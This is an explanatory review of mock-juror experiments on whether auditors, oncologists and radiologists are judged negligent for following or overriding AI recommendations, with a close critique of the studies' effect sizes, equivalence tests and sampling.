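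In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) varied whether AI or human members of the audit team chose which exceptions the auditors followed up. Jurors found more negligence when AI chose them. They also saw a stronger causal link to the failure and thought the failure more foreseeable, and these two judgments helped to account statistically for the difference in negligence ratings. Ratings were highest when AI made the choice and no professional standard covered this kind of analysis.

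The researchers connect this with algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm's judgment less than a person's. The effect of having no accepted standard also fits the older work on judges. An auditor who gives a task to AI with no accepted practice to point to may seem to be experimenting at the investors' expense.

*The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a 2022 conference paper, also reported that jurors were more likely to find an auditor negligent when AI performed an audit procedure than when human auditors did, particularly when the task was complex. Jurors considered the AI approach less trustworthy, which helped explain their verdicts.

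Using technology can also make an auditor seem less negligent. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion* compared software that examines every transaction with sampling, in an experiment with 800 jury-eligible adults. The auditors had also given an opinion on the client's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. The testing method had no overall effect on judgments of negligence. But jurors judged auditors who had declared the controls sound more negligent for sampling than for testing everything, while the method made no difference if the auditors had warned that the controls were weak.

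Jurors who had heard no warning may have looked for other signs of effort, such as checking every transaction. The software in this study widened the search by applying the client's own rules, whereas the AI in the experiment by Olvera and colleagues took over a choice that jurors might expect an experienced person to make. This difference may be why jurors viewed the software more favorably.

AI can also make an auditor look more impartial. Audit firms are paid by their clients and want to stay on good terms with them while appearing objective. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts on audit firm liability?*, Libby and Witz (2024) report two experiments that varied whether the firm had taken care to appear independent and whether a human or AI performed the audit procedures. Using AI significantly reduced how much an apparent conflict influenced jurors'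 liability judgments. In a later summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Auditing*, the researchers suggest that firms could use AI to make their audits look more objective.

These results suggest that jurors doubt AI's skill more than its honesty. If so, using AI would hurt an auditor accused of poor judgment and help one accused of being too close to the client. This inference is tentative because no single experiment here varied both accusations.

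All of these studies compare AI or other software with more traditional work by humans. None includes an auditor who reads an AI recommendation and overrides it, so they cannot measure whether jurors penalize an override. Earlier findings suggest that jurors who distrust AI might admire an auditor for ignoring it, but that they might blame the auditor more if they learn that the AI is highly accurate, as jurors did with the reliable aid in 2002.

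It is also unclear whether jurors partly blame the system itself. In *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability*, Kipp, Mauldin and Snow (2020) predicted that jurors would shift liability from the auditor to an autonomous system, even though people build and audit such systems.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American participants divided fault in cases about generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. A third gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The blame that had gone to the AI often moved to the victim and the user.

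The cases suggest a possible weakness in the shielding effect, although they did not involve auditors. A professional who followed bad advice may look less blameworthy because observers assign some of the blame to the software. But a court cannot order software to pay damages, and once jurors know this, the professional could lose part of that protection. A questionnaire that asks only how much the professional is to blame would not detect this loss.

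### What a staged trial adds, and what it leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from people who responded to a hypothetical lawsuit on their own. A filmed trial is closer to a real one because jurors watch the case unfold at courtroom pace and have more to think about than the detail the researcher changed. It is therefore a harder test of an aid's effect than a one-page story, where the aid can easily stand out.

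*Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that mock jury experiments are less informative about real juries when they use college students or omit cross-examination. Arkes and colleagues recruited jury-eligible adults from across the country rather than students. But about a third of those who received the trial DVD did not return usable answers, and people willing to watch a trial at home for a researcher may be more conscientious than the average juror.

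The most obvious omission is deliberation, since each of the 655 jurors gave an individual verdict, whereas a real jury discusses the case and decides together. Even if no jurors change their minds, combining their votes can magnify a small effect. Suppose that 38% of jurors would find against a doctor, as in the appendicitis study overall, and that overriding an aid raised this to 50%. A randomly chosen jury of twelve would then begin with a majority against the doctor about 39% of the time, instead of 13%. If early majorities tend to prevail, the 12-point difference among individual jurors would grow to about 26 points in jury verdicts.

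Discussion among jurors could reduce or increase the blame a doctor receives for overriding an algorithm. One juror may point out that a doctor who must always follow the algorithm's score serves no purpose, and others who had not thought of this may agree. Another may insist that the algorithm recommended surgery and the doctor did not operate, which is a simple and memorable argument.

Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012) studied the deliberations of fifty real civil juries in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, and they reject the common belief that jurors either ignore their legal instructions or are hopelessly confused by them. A jury that discusses what "reasonably careful" means might be less inclined to treat overriding an algorithm's advice as negligent in itself. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries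 that deliberated, and found that the definitions of key legal terms had consistent effects on decisions. Jurors could therefore judge the same override differently depending on how the judge words the standard of care.

Each side also chooses what evidence to present. Grenier, Robertson and colleagues (2025) found that jurors judged an auditor less negligent when the defense showed that the American audit regulator had inspected the disputed audit and found no fault. The inspection made the firm's defense more credible. A lawyer defending an auditor who had overridden an aid would look for similar outside support, and the plaintiff would look for an expert to say that the aid was excellent.

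Where the trial takes place also matters. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that federal courts tend to favor auditors more than state courts do, and that jurors with more education and business experience better understand the technical side of an audit. Jurors with strong local loyalties are more likely to side with a local company against an outside audit firm. An average across a national sample does not show these differences, which would be useful to a lawyer deciding whether to settle.

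Lawyers settle most cases, and they may not expect juries to react as mock jurors do. Fingland, Pickerd and Piercey, in *How Does High Uncertainty in Accounting Estimates Impact Auditor Litigation Risk?*, describe a study in which highly uncertain estimates in the accounts had opposite effects on the auditor's litigation risk in jury trials and in settlements between attorneys. If decision aids divide jurors and attorneys in a similar way, an auditor whom jurors would penalize for overriding an aid could still settle on good terms, and one whom jurors would sympathize with for following it could still pay a large settlement.

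## Experiments on AI advice about chemotherapy doses

Unlike the studies of AI in auditing, two experiments on cancer treatment include professionals who override an AI. Both build on a prediction about malpractice law by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. An AI that outperforms doctors must sometimes recommend treatment they would not have chosen, and Price and colleagues argued that the law discourages doctors from following such recommendations.

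*AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) uses the example of a patient with ovarian cancer. The standard treatment is 15 mg of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, while a nonstandard plan might use 75 mg. Most patients do well on the standard plan, but a few need a higher dose, and an AI might be able to identify them.

Price and colleagues worked through eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor accepts it. They concluded that under existing law a doctor risks liability only by departing from standard care and injuring the patient, whatever the AI recommended. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes their view that the safest use of medical AI is as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". A doctor who used AI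 this way would ignore it whenever it suggested something new. Price and colleagues added that the standard of care might change, perhaps quickly.

### Four models of how observers judge the doctor

Price and colleagues based their prediction on legal doctrine. Tobia and colleagues tested it on potential jurors. They set out four models, in which observers give the doctor credit for following the AI, for giving standard care, for both or for neither.

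| Model | Credit for following the AI | Credit for giving standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Follow AI | Yes | No |
| Follow standard care | No | Yes |
| Follow both | Yes | Yes |
| Discretionary | No | No |

Price and colleagues described the law as "follow standard care." Some legal scholars expect "follow AI" to replace it as the technology spreads. In the discretionary model, observers leave the choice to the doctor and judge all four combinations of advice and decision the same way.

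The first three models all predict that jurors will judge a doctor more favorably for accepting AI advice to give standard care. Their predictions differ when the AI recommends nonstandard care. A doctor who rejects that advice gives standard care, which is safer if jurors judge doctors by whether they gave standard care and riskier if jurors judge by whether they followed the AI. If jurors consider both, rejecting the advice counts both for and against the doctor.

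### The first experiment with potential jurors

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a sample of American adults that matched the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. A doctor reviews the patient's file, which includes a recommendation from Oncology-AI, a fully approved system that the hospital uses routinely. Depending on the version, the system recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepts or rejects the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harms the patient.

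Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

| AI recommends | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects | Gain from accepting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 | 1.90 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 | 0.54 |

Accepting the advice helped the doctor in both rows, but much more when the advice was standard. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of accepting the advice depends on what the AI recommended.

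The interaction has a simple meaning here. A doctor who accepts standard advice follows the AI and also gives standard care, while one who rejects it does neither. The 1.90-point gap is therefore the credit for both things together. With nonstandard advice, accepting earns the credit for following the AI but forfeits the credit for standard care, so the 0.54-point gap is the difference between the two. Writing A for the credit for following the AI and S for the credit for giving standard care:

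- A + S = 1.90
- A − S = 0.54

Solving these gives A = 1.22 and S = 0.68. If observers gave no credit for standard care, S would be zero, the two gaps would be equal, and there would be no interaction.

The doctor who neither followed the AI nor gave standard care scored 3.87. Adding 1.22 for following the AI gives 5.09, adding 0.68 for standard care gives 4.55, and adding both gives 5.77. These sums match the rest of the table. On average, participants behaved as if they gave the doctor separate credit for each choice, and following the AI counted for almost twice as much as giving standard care.

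The pattern fits "follow both", as Tobia and colleagues had predicted. It does not fit "follow standard care", under which participants should have rated the doctor who rejected the 4,500 mg dose higher than the one who accepted it. They rated the doctor who rejected it half a point lower.

Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and found the same two effects. This question is closer to the traditional legal test of custom, so the result does not seem to depend on which version of the standard of care a court applies. It is a little odd that a computer's recommendation made a nonstandard dose seem more customary. Participants may have assumed that if a hospital uses the system routinely, most of its doctors follow its advice.

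### Whether each juror weighs both factors

Tobia and colleagues argue against the possibility that half the participants cared only about the AI's advice and the other half only about standard care, a split that the average ratings could hide. They give two reasons. The ratings in each version clustered around a single peak, whereas two separate groups might have produced two peaks. Also, when the researchers asked participants how important each factor had been, 77% rated both at or above the middle of the scale.

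The single peak is weaker evidence than it looks. Two equally large camps with bell-shaped ratings produce two visible peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average.) The standard deviation in this experiment was about 1.7 points. If ratings within each camp were spread that widely, the camps' averages would have to differ by more than 3 points on a seven-point scale, and smaller disagreements would produce a single peak. The follow-up question is more direct, but people do not always report accurately what influenced them, and calling both factors important is an easy answer.

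A real jury has to agree, or nearly agree, on a verdict. Jurors who each feel torn might settle on a compromise view of the doctor, while jurors firmly split into two groups might argue about whether the AI matters at all.

### Participants who failed the comprehension checks

Of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 for failing comprehension checks and 11 for other reasons, such as taking the survey twice. This left 1,356, about two-thirds.

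After exclusions, 401 participants remained in the version where the doctor accepted standard advice, but only 284 remained in the version where the doctor rejected nonstandard advice. If the four groups began at roughly equal size, about 22% were excluded from the first and 45% from the second. A story about a doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives the usual treatment is probably more confusing, so the people who passed the checks on it may have been more attentive or better educated than those who passed the checks on the simpler story. Random assignment cannot correct for differences that arise afterwards. However, Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold when the excluded participants are included, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created the pattern.

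### The same story in the United States and Germany

Tobia and colleagues expected the advantage of accepting AI advice to grow. They had found that people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what seems common, and AI was becoming more common in medicine.

Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment in 2023 with American and German adults. They also surveyed German physicians in 2023 and 2024, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. After exclusions, they had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians. Participants imagined deciding a lawsuit, with members of the public acting as jurors and physicians as medical experts.

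| Group | Accepts standard | Rejects standard | Accepts nonstandard | Rejects nonstandard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

The American ratings came out in the same order as before. Doctors who accepted standard advice were rated best, those who rejected it were rated worst, and the two nonstandard versions fell in between. But the gaps were much smaller. Accepting standard advice gained the doctor 0.71 points instead of 1.90, and accepting nonstandard advice gained 0.13 instead of 0.54.

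| Group | Gain from accepting standard advice | Gain from accepting nonstandard advice | Credit for following the AI (A) | Credit for standard care (S) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.90 | 0.54 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.51 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Tacconelli and colleagues describe the American result as robust over time. That is fair for the pattern but not for the size of the effect, which changed in the opposite direction from the one Tobia and colleagues had expected.

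In 2023, the credit for following the AI was about a third of its earlier size, and the credit for standard care was a little over two-fifths of its earlier size. Since both shrank, participants seem more likely to have responded less to the details of the story in general than to have become warier of medical AI. Greater wariness should have reduced the credit for following the AI but left the credit for standard care about the same.

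The two experiments differed in ways that could produce this. They recruited from different commercial panels. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded 48% of the Americans they recruited, compared with about a third in 2020, although the 48% also includes people who never finished. The rating question asked about "a reasonable physician" in 2020 and about what "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have done in 2023. The plural may have prompted participants to imagine a range of doctors, at least one of whom might have made almost any given choice. Given these differences, the smaller gaps are poor evidence that public opinion changed.

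Even the lowest-rated doctor in the 2023 experiment scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale, in every group. In the 2020 experiment, only the doctor who rejected standard advice scored below 4. So the average participant usually leaned towards thinking that a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, and the experiments measure how much each choice strengthened or weakened that view.

German adults gave more credit for standard care than for following the AI, while Americans did the reverse. The Germans rated the doctor who accepted standard advice above the other three doctors, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Tacconelli and colleagues still classify the German adults under "follow both", but note that they responded more to the standard of care.

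### How close "equivalent" ratings are

Both papers call the ratings for accepting and for rejecting nonstandard advice statistically equivalent. This is a stronger claim than reporting no significant difference, since a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how researchers can support a claim that two groups are equivalent. They first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. They then test whether the true difference is below the top of the margin and whether it is above the bottom. If the data pass both tests, the researchers call the groups equivalent. A quick check is whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, fits entirely inside the margin.

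The result therefore depends on the margin, which both teams set in advance at half a standard deviation. That is a wide margin, about 0.9 points in the 2020 experiment. The doctor gained 0.54 points by accepting nonstandard advice, with a 90% interval from 0.31 to 0.77. Because this interval lies within the margin but excludes zero, the ratings count as equivalent even though they differ significantly.

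This is not a contradiction, because a large study can detect a difference that is real but too small to matter, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. They urge researchers to justify the margin by what a difference of that size would mean in practice. For a doctor facing a lawsuit, a difference matters if it changes how many jurors would find against the doctor. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve and half of the jurors would find against the doctor. If every rating rose by half a standard deviation, only 31% would, and few defense lawyers would consider that drop negligible.

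The margin is also wide enough to include a difference that Tacconelli and colleagues report as a clear preference for accepting standard advice. German adults rated the doctor who accepted standard advice 0.51 points above the one who rejected it (95% interval 0.27 to 0.76). Half a standard deviation in those groups was about 0.80, so by the same test the two ratings would also be equivalent.

The samples of American and German adults, which averaged at least 300 people per group, were large enough for a narrower margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.4 points. According to Lakens's table of sample sizes, a margin of 0.3 standard deviations needs 191 people per group for an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference, and a margin of 0.2 needs 429.

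Both of the 2023 lay samples would have passed at that margin. The 90% interval for the gain from accepting nonstandard advice ran from −0.10 to 0.36 among Americans and from −0.35 to 0.06 among Germans. The 2020 result would have failed, as would the result for physicians, which had an interval from −0.12 to 0.67. It therefore seems reasonable to say that members of the public in 2023 were nearly indifferent between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice, but much less safe to say so of the physicians.

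The researchers' conclusion that American jurors don't simply favor standard care is well supported, even without evidence that jurors judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally. If jurors did favor standard care, rejecting nonstandard advice would be clearly safer than accepting it. The 2023 interval is consistent with an advantage for rejection of at most a tenth of a point, and in 2020 acceptance had the advantage. The German results leave slightly more room for a preference for standard care, though most German adults would never decide a malpractice case.

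### Which model fits the German physicians

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the "follow both" model also describes the physicians best. Tobia and colleagues had said that this model predicts a significant interaction and the highest rating for accepting standard advice. But the interaction in the physicians' ratings was not significant (p = 0.23), and the doctor who accepted nonstandard advice scored 6.07, slightly above the 6.03 for accepting standard advice.

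"Follow AI" fits these results at least as well. It predicts that accepting the advice will be rated higher than rejecting it, whatever the advice is, and overall the physicians did rate accepting significantly higher. Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians seemed to give the AI more weight than the lay participants did, and that the physicians considered accepting either kind of advice equally reasonable.

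Still, the 248 people were divided among four versions, with about 62 in each. The estimated credit for standard care was 0.22 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.36, so physicians might give it no credit or as much as American adults did. The nonsignificant interaction doesn't rule out "follow both", but the paper provides little evidence for preferring it.

Physicians may also be content with a colleague whose decision is supported by either the AI or ordinary practice, a pattern that none of the four models quite describes. Three of the physicians' four averages are between 5.79 and 6.07. The fourth is 5.31, for the doctor who rejected standard advice and so had neither kind of support. Judging this way would be sensible for an expert, since either kind of support is some evidence that the decision was not reckless.

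The paper contains several misprints in the physicians' results. It gives their average rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale; the comparisons with the other groups imply 6.07. One passage repeats the American confidence interval in place of the physicians', which the abstract gives correctly. For the comparison between the two doctors who rejected the AI's advice, the table gives an interval that excludes zero and a p-value of 0.10, which cannot both be correct. A missing or misplaced sign would explain the discrepancy. None of these errors changes the argument, but anyone quoting the physicians' figures should check them against one another.

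A more substantial concern is that the physician sample grew after early results had been reported. A summary by Tacconelli (2023), in *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, reported results from 198 physicians and said they showed the American pattern. The final paper has 248 physicians. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely unless the researchers planned for it, and they had registered only a general plan to include physicians. The lay samples also changed slightly between the two reports, from 1,188 to 1,202 Americans and from 1,367 to 1,358 Germans.

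The physicians came from four academic hospitals and received access to the results instead of pay. Doctors who volunteer for a survey about AI on those terms may be more interested in AI than most. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that these physicians may also lack the specialist knowledge and courtroom experience of the experts whom German judges appoint.

The finding that physicians are lenient looks more reliable. Across all four versions, they rated the doctor's decision 0.67 points higher than American adults did, while German adults rated it 0.19 points lower than the Americans. National culture therefore cannot explain the physicians' leniency. The medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment showed the same tendency. In the early summary, Tacconelli speculated that malpractice suits would threaten German doctors more if lay jurors replaced the experts.

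### What jurors' views can and cannot establish

Price and colleagues could be right about how lawsuits end even if jurors are open to unusual AI advice, because an American judge can decide a case before trial if no reasonable juror could find for the patient. In both experiments, American participants gave the second-lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the 4,500 mg recommendation and gave the standard dose. But if nobody disputes that the dose was standard care, the judge will probably rule for this doctor before a jury hears the case.

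Because competent doctors can disagree, many American courts also let a doctor defend a treatment by showing that a respectable minority of the profession uses it. Doctors who keep to older methods could rely on this defense for some time after most of their colleagues begin to follow AI.

Jurors' views matter more when the experts disagree about what standard care was, or when the doctor accepted nonstandard advice and has to justify it. Their sympathy for following the AI could then decide the outcome. The experiments are therefore more useful for judging the risk of accepting unusual advice than the risk of rejecting it, because a doctor who rejects it has a defense that may not need a jury.

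In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, the original researchers discussed the limits of their evidence with two specialists in nuclear medicine. Herrmann was alarmed by the result, which he took to mean that people regard the AI as the doctor's superior and that a doctor who does not follow it is in serious trouble. Stremitzer replied that the doctor's judgment still matters, because a doctor with strong reason to think the AI is wrong can lower the chance of harm by rejecting its advice, and without harm there is no liability.

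Buvat asked whether a doctor who explained the decision would be judged differently. Tobia said that answering this would need a similar experiment. The gap seems important because a doctor's reasons are usually central to the defense in real litigation. A doctor who recorded why the AI's dose was unsafe for the patient might fare much better than one who simply rejected it. Stremitzer thought doctors should document such disagreements even when they follow the AI, because the records would show where doctors and the system regularly disagree.

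Expert testimony, which participants did not hear, could also change the result. If the experts for and against taking the AI's advice were equally persuasive, the differences between versions might remain. But laypeople might tend to believe or distrust experts who favor AI, a question the researchers left for later work.

Both experiments use the same story, which Tacconelli and colleagues kept so they could compare their results with the earlier ones. They warn that judgments may change with the stakes, the time pressure or the doctor's usual freedom to choose. The size of the departure from the standard dose probably matters too. Five times the standard dose is extreme, and people might give less weight to standard care if the AI recommended a dose only 10% above the standard.

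The system in the story was also easy to trust because it had regulatory approval and the hospital used it every day. Following it may have seemed like following hospital practice. Jurors in Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton's audit study gave weight to an aid only when it was highly reliable, so participants here might have given less weight to a new or unapproved system. Approval gives doctors less legal protection than participants may have assumed. Nielsen told Buvat and Herrmann that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration is a minimum condition for selling a product and usually does not protect a doctor from a malpractice claim.

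Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so the credit for following the AI could mean that following it protects a doctor, that overriding it counts against one, or both. This matters to hospitals deciding whether to adopt such a system, because both American and German adults rated a doctor who received nonstandard advice lower than one who received standard advice and accepted it. It is unknown whether the first doctor would have been rated higher with no advice.

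Both experiments also kept the harm constant, which Tacconelli and colleagues defend as a way to isolate the effects of the advice and the decision. The ratings therefore do not reflect how likely harm was.

Experiments use invented cases partly because real claims are scarce, but some real claims have begun to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article about NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service. The article reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims involving AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

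## Experiments on brain bleeds and cancers that a radiologist missed

If lawsuits involving AI become common, many will probably be about medical images, because radiologists already use AI widely and are usually sued over missed diagnoses. The first cases may come quickly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites figures from Cook County, Illinois, where the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first over CT after eight years, and the first over MRI after four. But Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a news report for Axios, that in November 2026 there were still few legal precedents on how AI changes a radiologist's liability.

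Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who include psychologists, radiologists and legal scholars, have run two experiments on how jurors might decide cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or cancer. They published the first in NEJM AI in 2025. It included a version without AI, which let them separate the override penalty from the shielding effect, something the chemotherapy experiments could not do.

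### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

The participants in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) were American adults whose main language was English. One group of 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Another 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and that patient died. In both cases the patient or the family sued. Participants then answered one yes-or-no question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?", and a "no" meant siding with the patient.

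Each participant read one of five versions. One version had no AI, in two the AI found the abnormality, and in two the AI also missed it. The versions in each pair differed only in whether participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. The results below are from the versions without that information.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
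| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| **Override penalty** | 16.6 points | 13.5 points |
| **Shielding effect** | 6.3 points | 1.7 points |

The override penalty was statistically significant in both cases (p = 0.01 for the bleed and p = 0.04 for the cancer). The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in every version, so the AI's correct warning alone led roughly one more participant in seven to side against the radiologist.

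Even without AI, most participants sided with the patient, perhaps partly because of hindsight bias.

If twelve jurors were each as likely as the participants in the bleed case to side against the radiologist, a majority would initially do so 56% of the time without AI and 92% of the time when the AI had found the bleed. Bernstein and colleagues did not test how deliberation would change that gap.

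### Whether a shared miss protects the radiologist

Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether a radiologist fares better when the AI misses the abnormality too. Neither result differed significantly from the version without AI (p = 0.33 for the bleed and p = 0.77 for the cancer). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, concludes from this that the AI's miss neither helped nor harmed the defense.

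That claim is a little too strong. If participants were spread evenly, about 130 people read each version of the bleed case, which gives the 6.3-point difference a margin of error of about 12 points. The AI's miss could therefore reduce blame by as much as 18 points or slightly increase it.

Averaging the two cases gives more precise estimates of 15 points for the override penalty and 4 points for the shielding effect, each with a margin of error of about 8 points. There is clearly an override penalty, but shielding might be modest or absent. It is less certain that the penalty is larger than the shielding effect. The gap between them is 11 points, and its margin of error is wider, at about 14 points, because chance variation in the no-AI group pushes the two estimates in opposite directions.

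In 2006, Pezzo and Pezzo found almost the reverse. Observers were more lenient towards a doctor who agreed with a wrong aid, but not clearly harsher towards one who went against a correct aid. People may now expect more of a computer than they did then, which would make ignoring it look worse. The two studies also asked different questions, and observers who feel slightly more lenient can lower a rating of fault without changing their answer to a yes-or-no question.

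### False discovery and false omission rates

Participants in the two remaining versions learned one of the AI's error rates. Those who read that the AI had found the abnormality learned that 50% of the scans it flags are normal (its false discovery rate). Those who read that the AI had missed the abnormality learned that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal (its false omission rate).

| Share siding with the patient | Rate not given | Rate given |
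|---|---:|---:|
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| AI found the cancer | 78.7% | 73.1% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| AI also missed the cancer | 63.5% | 56.4% |

In the bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms are false removed the penalty for overriding it. The share siding with the patient fell to 48.8%, which does not differ significantly from the 56.3% in the version without AI. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share from 78.7% to 73.1%, which was not a significant drop.

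Telling participants the false omission rate also helped the radiologist in the bleed case. Only 34.0% sided with the patient, 22 points fewer than when there was no AI, which is far more than chance would explain. So the AI strongly shielded the radiologist in the bleed case, but only when participants knew that it is rarely wrong about the scans it clears. The corresponding difference for cancer was about 9 points and could be due to chance.

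Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the two cases differ because participants see the illnesses and their outcomes as more or less severe. Another possible reason is that a false alarm does more harm in the bleed case. A stroke patient wrongly thought to have a bleed may miss the chance to get a clot-dissolving drug, which has to be given quickly, so radiologists have a reason to be cautious about reporting one. A false alarm for lung cancer usually leads to another scan. Participants may have thought that even a 50% chance of cancer was plainly worth checking.

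### What a 50% false discovery rate means

A good system can have a 50% false discovery rate, meaning that half of the scans it flags are false alarms. Suppose an AI with the error rates in the experiment reads 1,000 scans and flags 100 of them.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **AI flags the scan** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **AI clears the scan** | 9 | 891 | 900 |

This AI finds 50 of the 59 bleeds, or 85%, and gives a false alarm on only 5% of the scans without one. A flag raises the chance that a scan shows a bleed from about 6% to 50%, so a careful radiologist would look very closely at the scan before dismissing the flag.

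The false discovery rate also depends on how common bleeds are among a hospital's scans. If the same software read 1,000 scans of which only 20 showed a bleed, about three-quarters of its flags would be false, because there would be more healthy patients to flag by mistake. A lawyer could therefore use accurate figures to make the software seem either impressive or useless.

Participants heard only one error rate, and nobody disputed it. In a trial, the radiologist's expert might say that half of the AI's alarms are false, and the patient's expert would reply that it catches 85% of bleeds. Bernstein and colleagues did not test how jurors respond to both figures. Their results show that an error rate can help a radiologist when nobody challenges it, which is probably the most favorable condition for the defense.

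### Why error rates might change the verdict

Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to expect too much of AI, which he calls "magical thinking about AI" in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the *American Journal of Managed Care*. If participants assume that the AI is almost never wrong, a radiologist who contradicts it looks reckless to them, and telling them the AI's error rate corrects the assumption.

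This works well for the false discovery rate but badly for the false omission rate. If people believe that the AI never misses anything and it then misses a bleed, they should conclude that the bleed was practically invisible. Learning that the AI misses something in 1% of the scans it clears should weaken that excuse for the radiologist a little, but it made participants much more forgiving.

The NEJM AI paper, as quoted by AuntMinnie, suggests that reminding people that AI makes chance errors may make them more tolerant of such errors in general, including the radiologist's. This broader explanation would account for both results.

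But participants may also have been weighing the evidence. A 1% false omission rate makes the AI look very reliable when it clears a scan, so a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. A 50% false discovery rate makes the AI's alarms look less trustworthy, so ignoring one seems less careless. Jurors in the audit study by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton seem to have reasoned this way, since they gave weight only to a reliable aid.

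An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving some participants a false omission rate of 20%. If the rate only reminds participants that AI is imperfect, this higher figure should still help the radiologist, perhaps more than the original one did. It should help less if participants are weighing the evidence, because a poor system's failure to find a bleed is weak evidence of how visible the bleed was. Bernstein and colleagues used only one value of each rate, so their data fit both explanations.

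Like the audit study, the bleed case is evidence against the idea that people simply dislike it when a professional disobeys a machine, since the penalty disappeared when participants knew the AI's false discovery rate. If half of an AI's flags are false, a competent radiologist must override about half of them, so participants may have seen overriding the AI as an ordinary part of the job.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

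Hospitals can decide when radiologists see the AI's output, though they cannot control what a jury hears about error rates. In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the timing matters. They gave each of 282 participants one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In both versions, the radiologist overrode a correct flag.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compared single and double readings of a scan. In the single-reading version, the radiologist saw the AI's flag and then read the scan once. In the double-reading version, the radiologist read the scan without AI, saw the flag, and read the scan again. Participants sided with the patient less often after a double reading (74 of 140, or 52.9%) than after a single reading (106 of 142, or 74.7%), a difference of 22 percentage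 points with a margin of error of about 11.

Carey notes in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. The 56.3% comes from the 2025 experiment, because the new one had no version without AI. The comparison still seems reasonable. The new experiment's single-reading result was almost the same as the 72.9% in the 2025 experiment, so the two groups of participants probably judged the case similarly.

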